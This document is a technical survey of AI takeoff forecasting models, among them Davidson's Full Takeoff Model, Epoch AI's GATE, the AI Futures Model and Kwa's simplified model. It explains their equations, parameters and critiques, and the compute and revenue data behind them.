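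At its core are three production functions of the CES form, which *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out:

- **Goods and services.** Labor, capital and AI produce the world's output.
- **Hardware research.** The same kinds of input raise the number of operations a dollar buys.
- **Software research.** Labor and AI raise software efficiency, and compute for experiments takes the place of capital.

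People and AI share the cognitive tasks in each production function, while capital does a fixed share of the work that neither can do. Davidson guesses that unlimited AI labor without more machines would raise world output only about sixfold, and hardware research about a hundredfold. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is about 0.67. At that value, ignoring capital, automating half the tasks multiplies output by at least 2, as in Amdahl's law, and by up to 8 if AI labor is unlimited.

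Each time step turns the last step's output into new inputs:

1. The model multiplies software efficiency, operations per dollar and spending on the largest training run to get that run's effective compute.
2. This figure sets the automation fraction. In Davidson's central case, AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks at 10^32 operations and all of them at 10^36, measured with 2020 software.
3. The model divides labor, capital and effective compute among the three production functions and calculates what each produces.
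4. More goods and services mean a larger budget for training, and the two kinds of research improve chips and software. The next training run is larger, so AI can do more tasks.

The population and much of the investment grow on a fixed schedule. Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" to AI's potential once it could readily automate 6% of tasks. From then on, labor and capital for hardware research grow 17% a year instead of 4%, and labor for software research grows 25% instead of 20%. The share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap. Faster economic growth enlarges the budget, but after the wake-up, investors do not invest a larger share of it when the return on AI rises.

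With Davidson's best guess for every parameter, takeoff lasts about 5 years. It would last about 12 years if AI did none of the work, so the feedback cuts the time by more than half. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes running the model on 10,000 random draws of the parameters to account for uncertainty about them. The medians on the model's website are 2045 for AI that could automate all cognitive work and 3.6 years for takeoff. Davidson's report gives 2043 and 2.9 years, with an 80% interval for takeoff from 0.8 to 12.5 years. Epoch AI kept developing the model after its release, which may explain the difference.

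The date often quoted for Davidson's own settings, 2040, comes from a single run. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander describes the main scenario as fairly steady progress until about 2040, when AI can do much of AI and chip research itself, and extremely fast progress after that. The median result of many runs can differ from the result of one run that uses the median of every input. For example, if a forecast adds two delays, each equally likely to last 2, 5 or 20 years, setting both to their median gives a total of 10 years. But five of the nine equally likely combinations take 22 years or more, so the median total is 22 years.

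Links between parameters can also shift a median. If full automation needs relatively little compute, the gap between the compute needed for 20% and 100% automation cannot be very wide, so Davidson's draws exclude combinations of a low requirement and a wide gap. This lowers the median gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold and shortens the median takeoff from 5 years to 4. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy shortens the median takeoff further, to about 3 years. The single run shows what Davidson's preferred settings imply, while the median also reflects Davidson's uncertainty about them.

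### GATE: from dollars to effective compute

Epoch AI's paper *GATE* (2025) describes the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which replaces Davidson's investment schedule with a single planner who decides how much to consume and how much to invest in chips, research and ordinary capital. The model's three modules cover compute, automation and production.

In the first module, compute follows the same rule as in the minimal spending model, purchases less depreciation:

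dC/dt = I·H − δC.

I is the value of chips bought each year at list price, and H is the number of operations per year that a dollar of chips can perform. Writing E for effective compute, C·S, and g_S for the growth rate of software efficiency gives

dE/dt = I·H·S + (g_S − δ)·E.

H appears only in the term for new purchases, but g_S multiplies the whole stock, because a better algorithm can run on chips already in data centers and a better chip design can't improve them. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and buys another 50 each year. Doubling software efficiency immediately turns the 100 units into 200. Doubling hardware efficiency only raises the year's purchases from 50 units to 100. At the default depreciation rate, more than a fifth of the existing chips are still running five years later.

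Software and hardware both improve through a version of the research equation in which research spending, R, replaces labor and compute:

dS/dt = θ·R^α·S^(1−β).

The constant θ makes growth match its current rate. By default α is 0.14, so doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only 10%. Growth accelerates when the ratio α/β is above 1, and it is 1.25 for software and 5.2 for hardware. GATE prevents endless acceleration by slowing progress as each technology approaches a ceiling. The ceiling is 10,000 times the 2025 level for software and 100,000 times for hardware. Once software is 100 times more efficient than in 2025, which is halfway to its ceiling on a logarithmic scale, it improves at half the rate it otherwise would.

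Chips also cost more when the planner buys them quickly, because new factories take about two years to build. With the default settings, chips cost 1.3 times the list price if the planner adds 10% to the stock in a year, 3.8 times if it adds 50%, and 10 times if it adds 100%.

### From effective compute to automated tasks

GATE's automation module divides effective compute between training AI and running it. All training compute goes into one continuous run, and the cumulative total determines which tasks AI can do. GATE also assumes that AI can reason for longer when it runs, which by default has the same effect as roughly 300 times more training compute.

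The automation fraction, f, starts at about 10% and stays there until this adjusted training compute reaches about 10^30.5 operations. It then rises by 15 percentage points with every tenfold increase, reaching 100% at 10^36.5. Epoch AI chose the initial 10%, rather than measuring it, so that the share of world output spent on compute in the model would match the actual share.

Running AI supplies what GATE calls digital workers. The number of digital workers on a task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one person. The easiest task takes 10^15 operations per worker per year, based on early systems for reading printed characters. The hardest takes 10^24, based on estimates for the human brain. At GATE's starting chip prices, the hardware for one digital worker costs a tenth of a cent for the easiest task and $1 million for the hardest.

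Compute used for training cannot run digital workers at the same time, but training lets AI do more tasks later, or do the same tasks with less compute. AI can do a task that calls for 10 times more training than it has had, but running it then takes 100 times the usual compute. If a task would take more than 100,000 times the usual compute, the AI cannot do it. A larger training run reduces the extra compute needed by every copy of the AI. Training is therefore the better use of compute when many valuable tasks are just beyond what the AI can do, and running digital workers is better when there are too few of them for the tasks it can already do.

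### Output and the planner's choice

The production module combines people, digital workers and capital:

Y = A · N^0.65 · K^0.35.

Y is world output, K is ordinary capital, and A is the general level of technology, which GATE holds constant. N is effective labor, a CES combination of all tasks with σ of about 0.61. People displaced from automated tasks immediately move to the remaining ones, unless the user switches this off.

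The planner divides output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. The aim is to maximize

∫ e^(−(r−n)t) · (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) dt,

where c is consumption per person, r is a discount rate of 5% and n is population growth of 0.25%. With η at its default of 1.45, an extra dollar is worth only 37% as much to somebody who consumes twice as much. This gives the planner a reason not to sacrifice too much now for a richer future. A numerical optimizer searches for the best path of choices over the whole simulation, and the planner knows in advance how automation will unfold.

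Epoch AI calibrated most of the other values from earlier studies or rough arguments. Epoch AI's documentation gives the reasoning.

| Parameter | Default | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute to automate every task | 10^36.5 operations | Cotra's biological comparisons |
| Largest training run at the start of 2025 | 5 × 10^25 operations | Estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra |
| Compute available to run AI | 10^28 operations a year | World chip stock, reduced for other uses |
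| Hardware efficiency | 10^18 operations a year per dollar | Price of Nvidia's H100 chip |
| Depreciation of compute | 30% a year | Chip failures in the Titan supercomputer |
| Initial doubling time of software efficiency | 16 months | Studies of image and language models |
| Software ceiling | 10,000 times the 2025 level | Several speculative arguments |
| σ between tasks | 0.61 | Economy-wide estimates from 0.45 to 0.87 |

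### One extra dollar for one year

With these values and a few invented conditions, we can follow an extra dollar through the loop. We assume that AI can already do 30% of tasks without longer reasoning, and we leave out the harder tasks that longer reasoning would make possible. We also assume that yearly chip purchases equal half of the existing stock, that each automated task has 100 times as many digital workers as a human task has people, and that new compute is split equally between training and running AI.

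At that rate of expansion, the next dollar's worth of chips costs $8, so a dollar buys 12.5 cents' worth. These chips perform about 1.25 × 10^17 operations a year. By the end of the year about a quarter of them have failed, but software has improved by nearly 70%, so their effective capacity is about a quarter higher than at the start.

Half of this capacity adds to the training run, which raises f very slightly. The other half runs digital workers. On the hardest tasks in the example, which carry no penalty for longer reasoning, one worker needs about 5 × 10^17 operations a year, so the dollar pays for about seven weeks of work. A person earning the world's average pay of roughly $14,000 a year would make $1,900 in that time. But these tasks already have plenty of workers. With σ at 0.61, a hundredfold abundance cuts the value of another worker by a factor of about 2,000, so the seven weeks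 add roughly $1 to world output. If the planner puts 24% of output into AI, 24 cents go into the next round, and most of the original chips are still running.

The planner could instead spend the dollar on research. At GATE's starting budgets, software research would add about twice as much effective compute by the end of the year as buying chips, because the improvement applies to every chip in the world. Hardware research would add about a hundredth as much in the first year, because it improves only new chips and its budget is already 20 times larger.

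Training is the main reason the planner keeps spending even when chips become expensive. In the same example, a 1% larger training run automates another 0.065% of all tasks. When digital labor is abundant, this raises output by about 0.15%, or about $170 billion a year at the 2025 level of output. A planner who expects this gain will pay a lot to get it sooner.

### Predicted investment and growth

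The launch summary of Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) reports that investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. In the model, the economy grows during automation at 2 to 20 times its recent rate of about 3% a year. Even with modest returns to research, the simulated world accumulates enough effective compute within two decades to automate most tasks.

In the default simulation in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), the best level of AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24% of world output, and the economy grows 23% in 2027. Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, but exceeding 30% requires automating roughly 50–70% of tasks.

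Potlogea and Ho call the figure for 2027 extremely unlikely and "far too aggressive to be plausible". Epoch AI had given GATE three optional changes that make it more cautious:

- A "wedge" reduces the return on research, because a company captures only part of the benefit of its discoveries.
- Investors are unsure how far automation can go. In the version Potlogea and Ho tested, they see a 50% chance that it stops at 30% of tasks.
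- Workers whose tasks AI takes over cannot move to other tasks.

With all three frictions in place, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks. That is about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the 20th century. Growth becomes explosive near full automation. Potlogea and Ho conclude that large accelerations are more plausible than they had thought. Their result shows that these frictions are too weak to stop growth in GATE, but it is less informative about the real economy because every variant keeps the same production function and the same basic link between compute and automation.

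### Why predicted investment is so high

GATE's prediction of $25 trillion for 2025 is about 125 times Epoch AI's estimate of $200 billion for spending on compute in 2024. Adding the research wedge hardly changes the prediction, but adding investor uncertainty lowers it to 15% of world output, still about 80 times the 2024 figure.

The gap arises partly because the optimizer chooses the best path from the first moment of the simulation and does not have to start near actual spending. Potlogea and Ho also mention expected regulation and taxes, the unknown cost of robots, and investors' caution, but say it is not clear which factor matters most. They treat the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That inference is weak, since a model that overstated the returns to AI would produce the same gap.

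Much of the criticism concerns the planner, who is assumed to know how much compute it will take to automate each task. Real investors do not know this. The uncertainty option only partly fixes the problem, because all the possible automation curves are identical until one of them stops. It therefore makes investors in the model uncertain about how far automation will go, but not about how much compute the next task will take.

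A planner's choices can also differ from a market's. An economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI pointed out that the two would reach the same outcome if markets were complete and research had no side effects. In practice, companies invest too little because competitors benefit from their research, but they can also invest too much because they are racing for a dominant position and don't bear all the harm from the dangers they create. It is therefore uncertain whether a planner model overstates or understates investment.

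The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin raised related objections in a podcast episode, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Benzell noted that competing laboratories duplicate one another's training, so he would divide GATE's training compute by about five. When compute grows tenfold a year, this might delay the forecast by only a year. His larger objection was that GATE derives saving from the preferences of one imaginary household. As AI replaces labor, income moves from workers to owners of capital, who may save a different share of it, and government deficits also affect how much a country invests. Benzell would let users enter a saving rate directly. That would make the investment assumption easier to see, but saving would become exogenous again.

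### The automation curve and missing bottlenecks

Every forecast from GATE depends on the curve that converts effective compute into automated tasks. Benzell and Fradkin argued that nothing justifies the curve's particular shape. They call it a sigmoid, although the paper uses straight segments on a logarithmic scale. When Fradkin narrowed the range of compute over which automation happens from 55% to 40% of the distance to full automation, the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. Benzell chose the most pessimistic settings the website allowed and still got 10% growth in 2030. Because GATE can hardly produce a future without a takeoff, its forecasts give little evidence that a takeoff is likely.

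Epoch AI concedes that the evidence for the curve is weak and lists the curve among the inputs that matter most. By default, enough compute eventually automates every task, including physical ones. Users can cap automation below 100%, but a high cap changes little in the results before automation reaches it.

GATE's most serious omission may be the robots needed for physical work. A digital worker in the model needs only compute, but in reality one that lays bricks or picks fruit would also need a robot. Fradkin compared building enough robots to electrifying the world's cars, which is still unfinished. The need for robots was one of several reasons Benzell and Fradkin thought growth above 20% in 2027 very unlikely. Another was the short time left for reinvesting any gains. They put the chance at about one in a thousand before reading the paper and hardly changed their estimate afterwards.

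GATE also uses the same elasticity of substitution, σ, for every pair of tasks. Benzell asked how anyone could estimate it for trimming a hedge and pouring a latte. He recommended a low value, because a few irreplaceable tasks will hold back the economy even if most tasks are easy to substitute. The reviewer's main concern was that σ stays constant over time. AI that begins by helping experienced workers may later supervise or replace them, which would change how human and AI labor combine. The model also omits training data, regulation, adoption delays and the invention of new human jobs.

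Other omissions make GATE's forecasts too conservative. General technology never improves in the model, so AI automates existing tasks but doesn't invent better medicines, materials or factories. Epoch AI left such progress out partly because it can make growth diverge, which makes the planner's problem very hard to solve. AI also doesn't work directly on AI research. Research in GATE depends on spending, so AI speeds it up only by making the world richer. Potlogea and Ho note that for software efficiency to rise by several orders of magnitude in a year, GATE's entire economy would have to grow at an absurd rate, such as over 1,000%.

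The Full Takeoff Model lets AI take over research tasks, but most of its investment follows a preset schedule. GATE lets investment respond to expected returns, but omits the direct effect of AI on research. So neither model represents the whole feedback loop between investment and AI-driven research. Both also take the compute needed for full automation from Cotra's biological comparisons, so their dates are not independent estimates.

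## Simulations of AI research inside a laboratory

GATE and the Full Takeoff Model cover the whole economy and treat AI research as one sector among several. Other simulations model a single company and take its spending as given. The modeler specifies how many chips and researchers the leading AI company will have each year, and the equations determine how fast its software improves and how much of the research can be done by AI.

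Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues released the most detailed of these, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025 and revised it in August 2026. Kwa's model, published two months after the first version, describes the same process with 8 parameters instead of 33.

### What goes into the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has two main exogenous inputs, the leading company's compute and its human workforce. Fixed shares of the compute go to training, experiments and running automated coders. Letting the company choose the best split would be more realistic, but "best" is hard to define. For example, a company that only wanted the most capable AI by the end of the year would use all its compute for experiments and then, at some point, switch it all to training.

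Software efficiency, the automation of coding and the quality of research decisions are endogenous in the model. Training data improves in step with algorithms. AI does not design chips, speed up their production or enlarge the economy. The same equations apply in all three stages, but a different part of the loop matters most in each.

### Automating coding

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI for which the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To estimate how much effective compute this takes, the December version extrapolated the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. (The August version also uses uplift and revenue.)

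The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute. The curve levels off at 105% rather than 100%, so coding becomes fully automated at a finite level of effective compute. AI does a newly automated task somewhat faster than people do, and gets faster as effective compute grows.

Coding affects research in three steps:

1. A CES function combines human and AI labor on all the coding tasks into total coding labor, G. Its elasticity of substitution, σ, is about 0.33, so unfinished tasks hold back the rest.
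2. The model takes roughly the square root of G, to allow for the diminishing returns to parallel work.
3. A second CES function combines this with experiment compute to give experiment throughput, X:

X = [w · (G^0.5)^ρ + (1−w) · (C^0.65)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ ≈ −0.155.

Here C is the compute for experiments, w is the weight on labor, and ρ gives the σ of about 0.87 mentioned earlier.

If AI can do 90% of coding tasks, its labor on them is plentiful, and experiment compute stays fixed, people move to the remaining tenth and G rises 32-fold. The square root reduces this to 5.6. With equal weights on labor and compute, X rises only 2.2-fold, because most of the extra code can't run until chips are free. It is very uncertain how severe this bottleneck would become. The builders' 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labor would speed up research runs from 2x to 201x.

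### Automating research taste

Faster coding gets experiments done sooner but doesn't improve the choice of experiments. The second stage therefore adds research taste, T, which is skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. Taste multiplies throughput in the research equation:

dS/dt = T · X · S^(1−β).

The December version sets the median researcher's taste at 1 and that of a researcher in the top 0.1% at 3.7, so each experiment the top researcher selects is worth 3.7 times as much as one the median researcher selects. AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and its judgment replaces that of every researcher it surpasses. The company's taste is the average across its staff after these replacements.

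This makes the benefit small at first. On these figures, an AI with the taste of the median researcher raises the company's average by about 12%, since it improves only the decisions of the weaker half. An AI that matches the top researcher, which the builders call a Superhuman AI Researcher, raises the average 3.4-fold. The second stage ends when this AI arrives, because the company no longer needs people to do AI research.

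The evidence for this part of the model is thin. A survey with 12 respondents supports the assumption that taste rises exponentially with a researcher's rank, measured in standard deviations. There is nothing to measure beyond the human range. Continuing the curve to nine standard deviations above the median would make each experiment about 45 times as valuable, but nobody knows whether experiments that good exist. The model does cap taste. Averaging may also understate the value of the best researchers, who set the direction for everybody else.

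### Growth after full automation

In the third stage, more coding labor adds little because experiment compute is the bottleneck. Any acceleration from software has to come mainly from taste. Let m be the percentage by which taste improves when effective compute rises by 1%. With compute and coding labor held fixed, the research equation becomes

dS/dt ∝ S^(1+m−β).

This is the equation for automated research with fixed compute, with m in place of α. If m is greater than β, each doubling of taste takes less time than the last, which the builders call a taste-only singularity. Each doubling time is 2^(β/m − 1) times the previous one. Lifland's central values in December were about 0.25 for m and about 0.32 for β, so each doubling took 20% longer than the one before. Successive doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations.

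Compute keeps growing in the model, so AI can reach superintelligence without this kind of singularity. Superintelligence here means an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. With Lifland's parameters, the median time from Automated Coder to superintelligence was about five years, and 26% of simulations took less than a year. Lifland's own forecast for that share was higher, at 30%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy.

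The central case is close enough to the threshold that modest revisions can change whether each doubling takes more or less time than the last. In August 2026, Lifland raised the ratio of top to median taste from 3.7 to 4 and the rate at which AI gains taste by about a tenth, citing a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. If nothing else changed, m would rise to about 0.29, and each doubling would take only 7% longer than the last. Kokotajlo assumes that AI gains taste even faster. Using that rate with Lifland's other parameters gives an m of about 0.38, and each doubling would take 11% less time than the last. No published measurement of research taste is precise enough to distinguish between these cases.

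### Why the revision simulates the leading training run

The December version calculated capability as training compute multiplied by current software efficiency, so the company's best AI became more capable as soon as researchers found a better training algorithm. A real company has to train a new system first. If training takes three months and software efficiency doubles every month, the finished system uses algorithms that are an eighth as efficient as the newest ones.

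The AI Futures Project therefore added an explicit simulation of the leading AI's training run in August 2026. The change made takeoff somewhat slower and reduced the chance of a very fast one. It also lets forecasters study policies that limit the compute available for AI development, which was the original reason for adding it.

The effect resembles the minimum generation time in Ord's analysis. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an idea of its size. Training a leading system takes about three months. If it still does when AI first automates AI research, simple models suggest that a software-driven explosion probably can't finish within 10 months. That speed becomes much more plausible if training runs have already shrunk to a month or less. Developers can also improve a system after its main training run, or make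 it cheaper to run, so some gains don't have to wait for the next training run.

Even the revised model may leave out delays. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in August, gives a 25% chance that unknown sequential steps prevent a takeoff shorter than six months. He defines takeoff here as the time from the Automated Coder to an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so these durations are not comparable with Davidson's.

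The revision also corrected the estimate of today's growth in effective compute, which the earlier code calculated as if people did all the research. Once AI was noticeably speeding up the work, this understated how much growth in effective compute had produced recent gains in time horizon, so the code predicted the Automated Coder too early. The schedules for compute and labor still date from December 2025. Halstead considers them rough and has since come to expect more capital spending.

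The forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August revision changed the group's dates only slightly.

### Kwa's model

Kwa reduces the process to two equations:

dS/dt = [L/(1−f)]^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = 1/[1 + (E₅₀/(C·S))^v].

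The first is the research equation with L/(1−f) in place of L, as described earlier. In the second, E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the work in AI research, and v sets how quickly automation advances from there. The METR note gives these values:

| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5x a year |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
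| Automation fraction, f, in January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Labor's share of returns, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Total returns, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty exponent, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labor, L | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute, C | 2.6x a year until 2029; then growth slows from 2x a year in 2030 to 1.25x in 2058 |

In the median simulation, AI can do 99% of AI research in 2032 (late 2032 in the note's summary, mid-2032 in its discussion). In most simulations, software efficiency rises by a factor of 1,000 to 10 million by 2035, and research output rises by a factor of 300 to 3,000. Kwa built the model in about 15 hours and does not put much weight on the exact date.

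Three of the assumptions are deliberately conservative:

- **No built-in acceleration of capability.** The forecast starts from software efficiency growing 5x a year, and does not assume that each doubling of time horizon is easier than the last.
- **No full automation.** f approaches 1 but never reaches it, so people always have something left to do.
- **No substitution between tasks.** Research is limited by the tasks that AI cannot do, as in Amdahl's law, however much AI produces on the others.

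### One step through the equations

If f rises from 0.4 to 0.9, people who had been covering 60% of the tasks now cover 10%, so labor per remaining task rises 6-fold. With α = 0.2, this multiplies research output, meaning everything in the first equation except S^(1−β), by 6^0.2 = 1.43. With ζ = 0.7, one year of compute growth multiplies output by more, 2.6^0.7 = 1.95.

The rise in f would also take longer than a year. With 1/v = 2.8, near the middle of Kwa's range, the rise requires about 1,500 times as much effective compute. At the starting rates, software efficiency grows 5x a year and compute grows 2.6x, so effective compute grows 13x a year and the rise takes 2.8 years. In that time, compute growth alone multiplies research output almost sevenfold.

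Meanwhile, further improvements get harder to find. At β = 0.5, a fivefold gain in software efficiency cuts its percentage growth rate to 45% of what it would otherwise be. In the same year, compute growth and a doubled human workforce multiply research output by 1.95 × 1.15 = 2.24. The two effects almost cancel, so software efficiency would keep growing about 5x a year even if AI did no more of the research than before. At β = 1, the growth rate would fall by more than half.

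The forecast therefore depends heavily on the schedule for compute. At 1/v = 2.8, raising f from 0.4 to 0.99 takes about 1.2 million times as much effective compute. If effective compute kept growing 13x a year from January 2026, f would reach 0.99 in mid-2031. That date is within about a year and a half of the full model's median, partly because automation adds less than one might expect and partly because the scheduled growth in compute and labor slows after 2029.

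Automation can't produce a singularity in Kwa's model if compute is fixed. As f approaches 1, the labor multiplier 1/(1−f) grows in proportion to S^v, so the exponent on S in the research equation approaches 1 + α·v − β. Across Kwa's ranges, α·v is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so this limit is below 1 and software growth must eventually slow unless compute or human labor keeps growing. The model isn't evidence against a software-only explosion, because its assumptions rule one out.

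The starting value of f is also uncertain. The range of 0.25 to 0.5 implies an uplift of 1.33x to 2x in January 2026. Kwa later inferred from Anthropic's code output that the uplift there was above 2x, which would put f above 0.5 by the second quarter. Others at METR disagree with the analysis.

### Which differences move the date

The dates from the two models refer to different milestones. An Automated Coder replaces software engineers, while 99% automation in Kwa's model covers all of AI research, including choosing experiments. The Superhuman AI Researcher is closer to Kwa's milestone, and in December 2025 Kokotajlo expected it in 2031. The assumptions behind the dates differ as follows.

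| Assumption | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model | Effect of Kwa's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution between tasks | σ ≈ 0.33 | σ = 0 | later, by months |
| AI's speed on automated tasks | limited at first, then rising | never a bottleneck | earlier |
| Top of the automation curve | 105% | 100%, never reached | later, by a year or more |
| Labor and experiment compute | σ ≈ 0.87 | σ = 1 | slightly earlier |
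| Effective compute needed for automation | extrapolated from time horizon in the December version | set by current f and by v | earlier or later |
| Research taste | a separate skill | part of f | slower progress after coding is automated |

Substitution between tasks affects research output much less than it affects effective labor. When 99% of tasks are automated (f = 0.99) and AI labor is plentiful, effective labor rises 1,000-fold if the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.33 and 100-fold if it is 0. In Kwa's research equation with α = 0.2, output rises 4-fold in the first case and 2.5-fold in the second. About eight months of compute growth would make up the difference.

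The level at which the automation curve flattens has a larger effect. At 1/v = 2.8, moving from 50% to 99% automation takes about 390,000 times as much effective compute if the curve levels off at 100%. If it levels off at 105%, moving from 50% to complete automation takes about 5,700 times as much. If effective compute grows 13x a year, the first increase takes 1.6 years longer than the second. Kwa finds the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary. The AI Futures Project wants some number above 100%, because a curve that levels off at 100% implies that people will always be better at some important coding tasks. It is hard to tell a ceiling of 100% from one of 105% using data from a period when AI does less than half of the work.

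The choice between Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) and a slightly lower σ makes little difference before full automation. Kwa estimates that the ratio of effective labor to compute changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 before then. The AI Futures Model takes the square root of coding labor, so a hundredfold rise counts as tenfold, and over that range the two forms give nearly the same output. Once coding is fully automated, labor can grow much further, and Cobb-Douglas would allow unlimited progress on a fixed stock of chips. The AI Futures Project rejects that implication. Kwa finds it less implausible, since unlimited compute might let developers find algorithms in months that would otherwise take people billions of years to find.

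Kwa says Cobb-Douglas is the only simplification that shortens the forecast, but the assumption that automated tasks never hold up the work should shorten it too. Kwa's model leaves out a bottleneck that the AI Futures Model includes, which occurs when an AI can do a task but needs scarce chips to do it quickly.

By far the largest potential difference comes from time horizon. In the December model, changing the parameter that sets whether successive doublings of time horizon get easier could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project expects doublings to get easier because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth would never reach. Kwa replies that time horizon is too poorly defined to determine this parameter precisely, and prefers to start from the share of research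 that AI already automates. This replaces a guess about how time horizon relates to automation with guesses about f and v, but researchers can measure those more directly, for example by comparing how much successive AI systems speed up the same kind of work.

### Detail and simplicity

Kwa admires the ambition of the AI Futures Model and accepts that modeling takeoff may need a complex model, but he objects that additional parameters make a model harder to understand, more sensitive to its assumptions and easier to overfit. Eight parameters are few enough for a reader to see that β and v largely determine the date.

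The AI Futures Project argues that a detailed model exposes assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden in a forecaster's intuition. The model's history supports this. The earlier model, which accompanied the scenario *AI 2027*, implicitly assumed that a permanent 2x uplift would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency. In the research equation, the growth rate doubles at first and then falls back as improvements get harder. Correcting this and lowering the estimates of early uplift delayed the median for full coding automation by about two years, and adding experiment compute as an input delayed it by about another year. With other revisions included, the new model moved the median by three to five years, which the AI Futures Project describes as a larger change than new evidence had produced.

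The same episode is a reason for caution, because a group of specialists published a detailed model without noticing one of its most important assumptions, and the current version has even more parts. Lifland set his December 2025 median for the Automated Coder at mid-2032, later than the model's late 2030, to allow for unknown errors and shortages of training data. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff than on the date of the Automated Coder, because researchers understand so little about how automated research would behave.

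Kwa infers from the simpler version that the main conclusions are fairly robust to simplification. This only weakly supports the dates, because Kwa drew on existing forecasting models for the parameter ranges, and the compute schedule after 2030 approximates the one in the AI Futures Model. If that schedule is too optimistic, both models' forecasts will be too early.

The simpler model predicts the date of near-complete automation almost as well as the fuller one, since most of the additional parameters describe effects that are small before then or that no data can yet measure. It predicts what happens afterwards poorly because it omits full automation, separate gains in research taste and the time needed to train new systems, which largely determine whether progress speeds up or slows down.

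### What happens if compute slows down

Both models need a schedule for compute, and compute may not keep growing at its recent pace. In November 2025, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimated the effect of a slowdown with two equations. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, time horizon depends only on effective training compute, and software efficiency depends only on experiment compute and its own past level:

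time horizon = F(C_train · S)

dS/dt ∝ C_exp^ζ · S^(1−β).

F can be any smooth function. When experiment compute grows at a steady rate, software growth settles at ζ/β times that rate. If training and experiments also take constant shares of total compute, effective compute grows (1 + ζ/β) times as fast as total compute.

From 2019 to 2025, both compute and time horizon grew at roughly constant rates. The equations can match both trends only if a 1% increase in effective compute always raises time horizon by the same percentage, γ. This gives

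growth of time horizon = γ · (1 + ζ/β) · growth of compute.

If compute growth halves, growth in time horizon halves too. The multiplier between them is the ratio of past horizon growth to past compute growth, so a forecaster can calculate it without knowing γ, ζ or β separately.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing AI systems of different sizes within two groups, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Systems in each group had nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. On a logarithmic scale, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within the groups, and 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each system used its training compute. But the researchers inferred most of the time horizons from other tests, and the curve flattened slightly among the largest systems. Two groups are also too few to show that γ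 will stay constant at the frontier.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending to 2030 and assumes that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate. Compute stays close to its earlier trend until about 2028, then grows more slowly. AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, it reaches that horizon seven years later than on the old trend. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown begins.

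The delays grow if the flattening among the largest systems is real. If the model has γ fall as compute rises, a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two. Adding human researchers to the model has a smaller effect. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing at the same rate, halving compute growth reduces the growth of time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

Because the model has no AI labor, it rules out acceleration from software alone. With experiment compute fixed, the percentage growth rate of S can only fall, and adding a million automated researchers wouldn't change that. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their forecast holds only if compute is the main bottleneck, or until a software-only singularity begins. Their check with human researchers doesn't remove this limit, because it leaves out AI researchers whose numbers or skill grow with S.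 If AI labor can partly replace experiments, for example by choosing them better, a compute slowdown would cause shorter delays than the model predicts.

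## Estimating the links from company and industry data

The simulations rely mostly on calibrated parameters. Forecasters might instead be able to estimate some of these from AI companies' purchases, hiring and sales, which reflect how the companies responded as prices and technology changed. But the public data cover only a short period, and almost everything they measure has grown at the same time.

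### What the public figures cover

Epoch AI assembles most of the public figures from financial reports, company statements and press coverage. The growth rate for chips below comes from its *Data Insights*, and the growth rates for compute spending from its *Publications*. The revenue figures come from *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) and *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

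| Quantity | Latest level | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | – | 2.5x a year since 2024, about 6x in 2023 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | 4x a year |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | about $50 billion planned for 2026 | 3x a year |
| Anthropic's revenue | over $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 | 9x in 2025, faster in early 2026 |
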